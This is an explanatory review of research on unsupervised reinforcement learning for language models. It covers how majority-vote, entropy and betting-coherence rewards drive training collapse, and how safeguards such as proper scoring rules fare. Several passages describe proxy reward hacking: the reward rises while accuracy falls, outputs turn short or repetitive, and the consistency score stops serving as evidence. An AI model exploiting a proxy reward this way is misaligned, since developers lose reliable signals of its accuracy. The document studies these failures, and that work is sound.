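### Early gains, then collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics problems, and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

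Training a model on its own majority vote strengthens whatever answer it already prefers. If each round fully optimized the reward, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. With β = 1, a 60% share would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. Real training steps are smaller, but He et al. prove that the share still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and each step raises its share.

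This calculation does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In an example from *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026), the correct answer is 13 but most samples give 4, so samples that answer 4 receive the maximum reward and those that answer 13 receive none.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one. The effects on other problems were less predictable. When the researchers trained on single problems whose best-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. So training can improve a model even when it reinforces a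 mistake, which may help to explain the early gains.

Different rewards also failed in different ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, or distance of the next-token probabilities from uniform | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average entropy or log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |

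The second reward favours short answers because an answer's probability shrinks as it gets longer. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its score by repeating predictable words.

Majority voting also reduced the model's entropy faster than training with correct answers did. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy can collapse in training with verifiable rewards too, which depend on correctness, and that models whose entropy collapsed more were worse calibrated.

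### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently raised the reward without improving the answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another. The shared parameter pushes every answer in the same direction, as a general preference for one number would.

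With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so its answer takes longer to settle as N grows. The shared parameter receives the signal from all of them, and its growth rate does not depend on N. A larger set of problems therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the separate answers settle. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

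problems, where δ is the size of the initial random bias and λ is now the strength of the shared parameter's effect. G is smaller if the model starts out more confident. Halving λ roughly quadruples the threshold.

In one set of simulations, the model initially gave its preferred answers a probability of 62%, and those answers were correct for 80% of the problems. With more than about 536 problems, the model gave the same answer to every problem and its accuracy fell to chance. This collapse never occurred when the initial probability was above 79%.

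Ding then trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to cancel any shared push never collapsed, while almost every run collapsed when Ding added a strong shared push. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but predictions made before training matched the outcome in only 71% of cases. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

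### Testing the safeguards

Ding tried adding a reward for variety across different problems, which penalizes a model for giving them all the same answer. In the simplified model, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. The neural network also stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Checking only whether the answers were balanced would have missed this failure.

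Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against a gambler who could bet on only two statements at a time. The bets compared a statement with its negation, or one statement in two question formats. The task loss already used facts with known answers.

The betting penalty cut the typical profit from negation bets to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for training on the facts alone. But two of the four runs lost accuracy, and their answers to questions that required a chain of comparisons were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every credence was 0.5 and another in which the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but bore little relation to the truth. Limiting the bets made training practical but did not prevent these trivial solutions.

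**Scoring on known facts.** Dragonevskiy then added a proper scoring rule for statements in the bets whose truth was known:

penalty = 0.5 × (p − t)²

Here p is the credence, and t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If a statement is true, credences of 0.6 in it and 0.4 in its negation have a total penalty of 0.16. Swapping the two credences raises the penalty to 0.36, so the two corrections are no longer equally good.

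This experiment used a smaller weight on the betting penalty (λ = 0.3 instead of 1) and ten runs. Each run saved the version of its model that performed best on separate facts and bets. Eight runs met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it, and one clearly got worse. Comparison with a version that used the scoring rule but no betting penalty shows what each part contributed.

| Training | Negation bets, median profit | Bets across formats, mean profit |
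|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Known facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and scoring rule | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, scoring rule and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The scoring rule alone reduced contradictions between statements and their negations but did not make the two formats agree. The betting penalty improved agreement between the formats. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with all three parts of the training and 83.2% with the facts alone, so training for coherence did not reduce accuracy here.

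The same settings were less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Two other choices of weights did not cause a collapse, but Dragonevskiy tried each only twice. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, five of six runs were stable. The scoring rule therefore helps, but using it and checking whether the weights suit a new model both require labels.

Dragonevskiy also tested relations that training had not used, including transitivity, the rule that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. The average profit from transitivity bets was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone, and 0.0015 with the scoring rule and the betting penalty. In the earlier experiment without the scoring rule, bets on "A and B" showed no clear improvement.

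Phi-3.5-mini's improvement carried over only partly to a new wording. After the model had trained with one Russian phrase for negation, the typical profit was 0.0000076 with that phrase and 0.0052 with another. The 0.0052 is still far below the 0.126 for the version without the betting penalty. Testing on held-out relations can detect this kind of narrow learning, but it can't detect a system that is certain of a single world, because such a system's credences satisfy every relation.

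Another option is to reward answers that pass an external test, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. He et al. report preliminary evidence that rewards based on verification can keep improving a model without the usual collapse. This works only for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

### The score as an independent check

Training a model on a consistency measure can destroy the measure's value as evidence of accuracy. Suppose half of a developer's models are accurate, and 90% of the accurate models and 20% of the others pass a consistency test. A model that passes then has an 82% chance of being accurate. If the developer trains all the models on the test until 99% of each group pass, without changing their accuracy, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being accurate, the same as one chosen at random.

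The relation between reward and accuracy can even reverse during training, as He and colleagues found when accuracy fell while the reward rose. Someone watching only the reward would have concluded that the model was still improving, so choosing the right moment to stop required measuring accuracy against known correct answers.

Andrews therefore recommends betting losses as a measure and a regularizer, "not a standalone objective". Even when a betting loss is only part of the training objective, it no longer provides independent evidence on the questions used in training. A developer can reserve other wordings, relations and subjects for testing, but the model may do well on them only because it has learned to be consistent more generally.

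A low score is more informative if the developer never trained for it. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts of real events and found that its credences also became more coherent. Their training did not reward coherence, so the model had not simply learned to pass the test.
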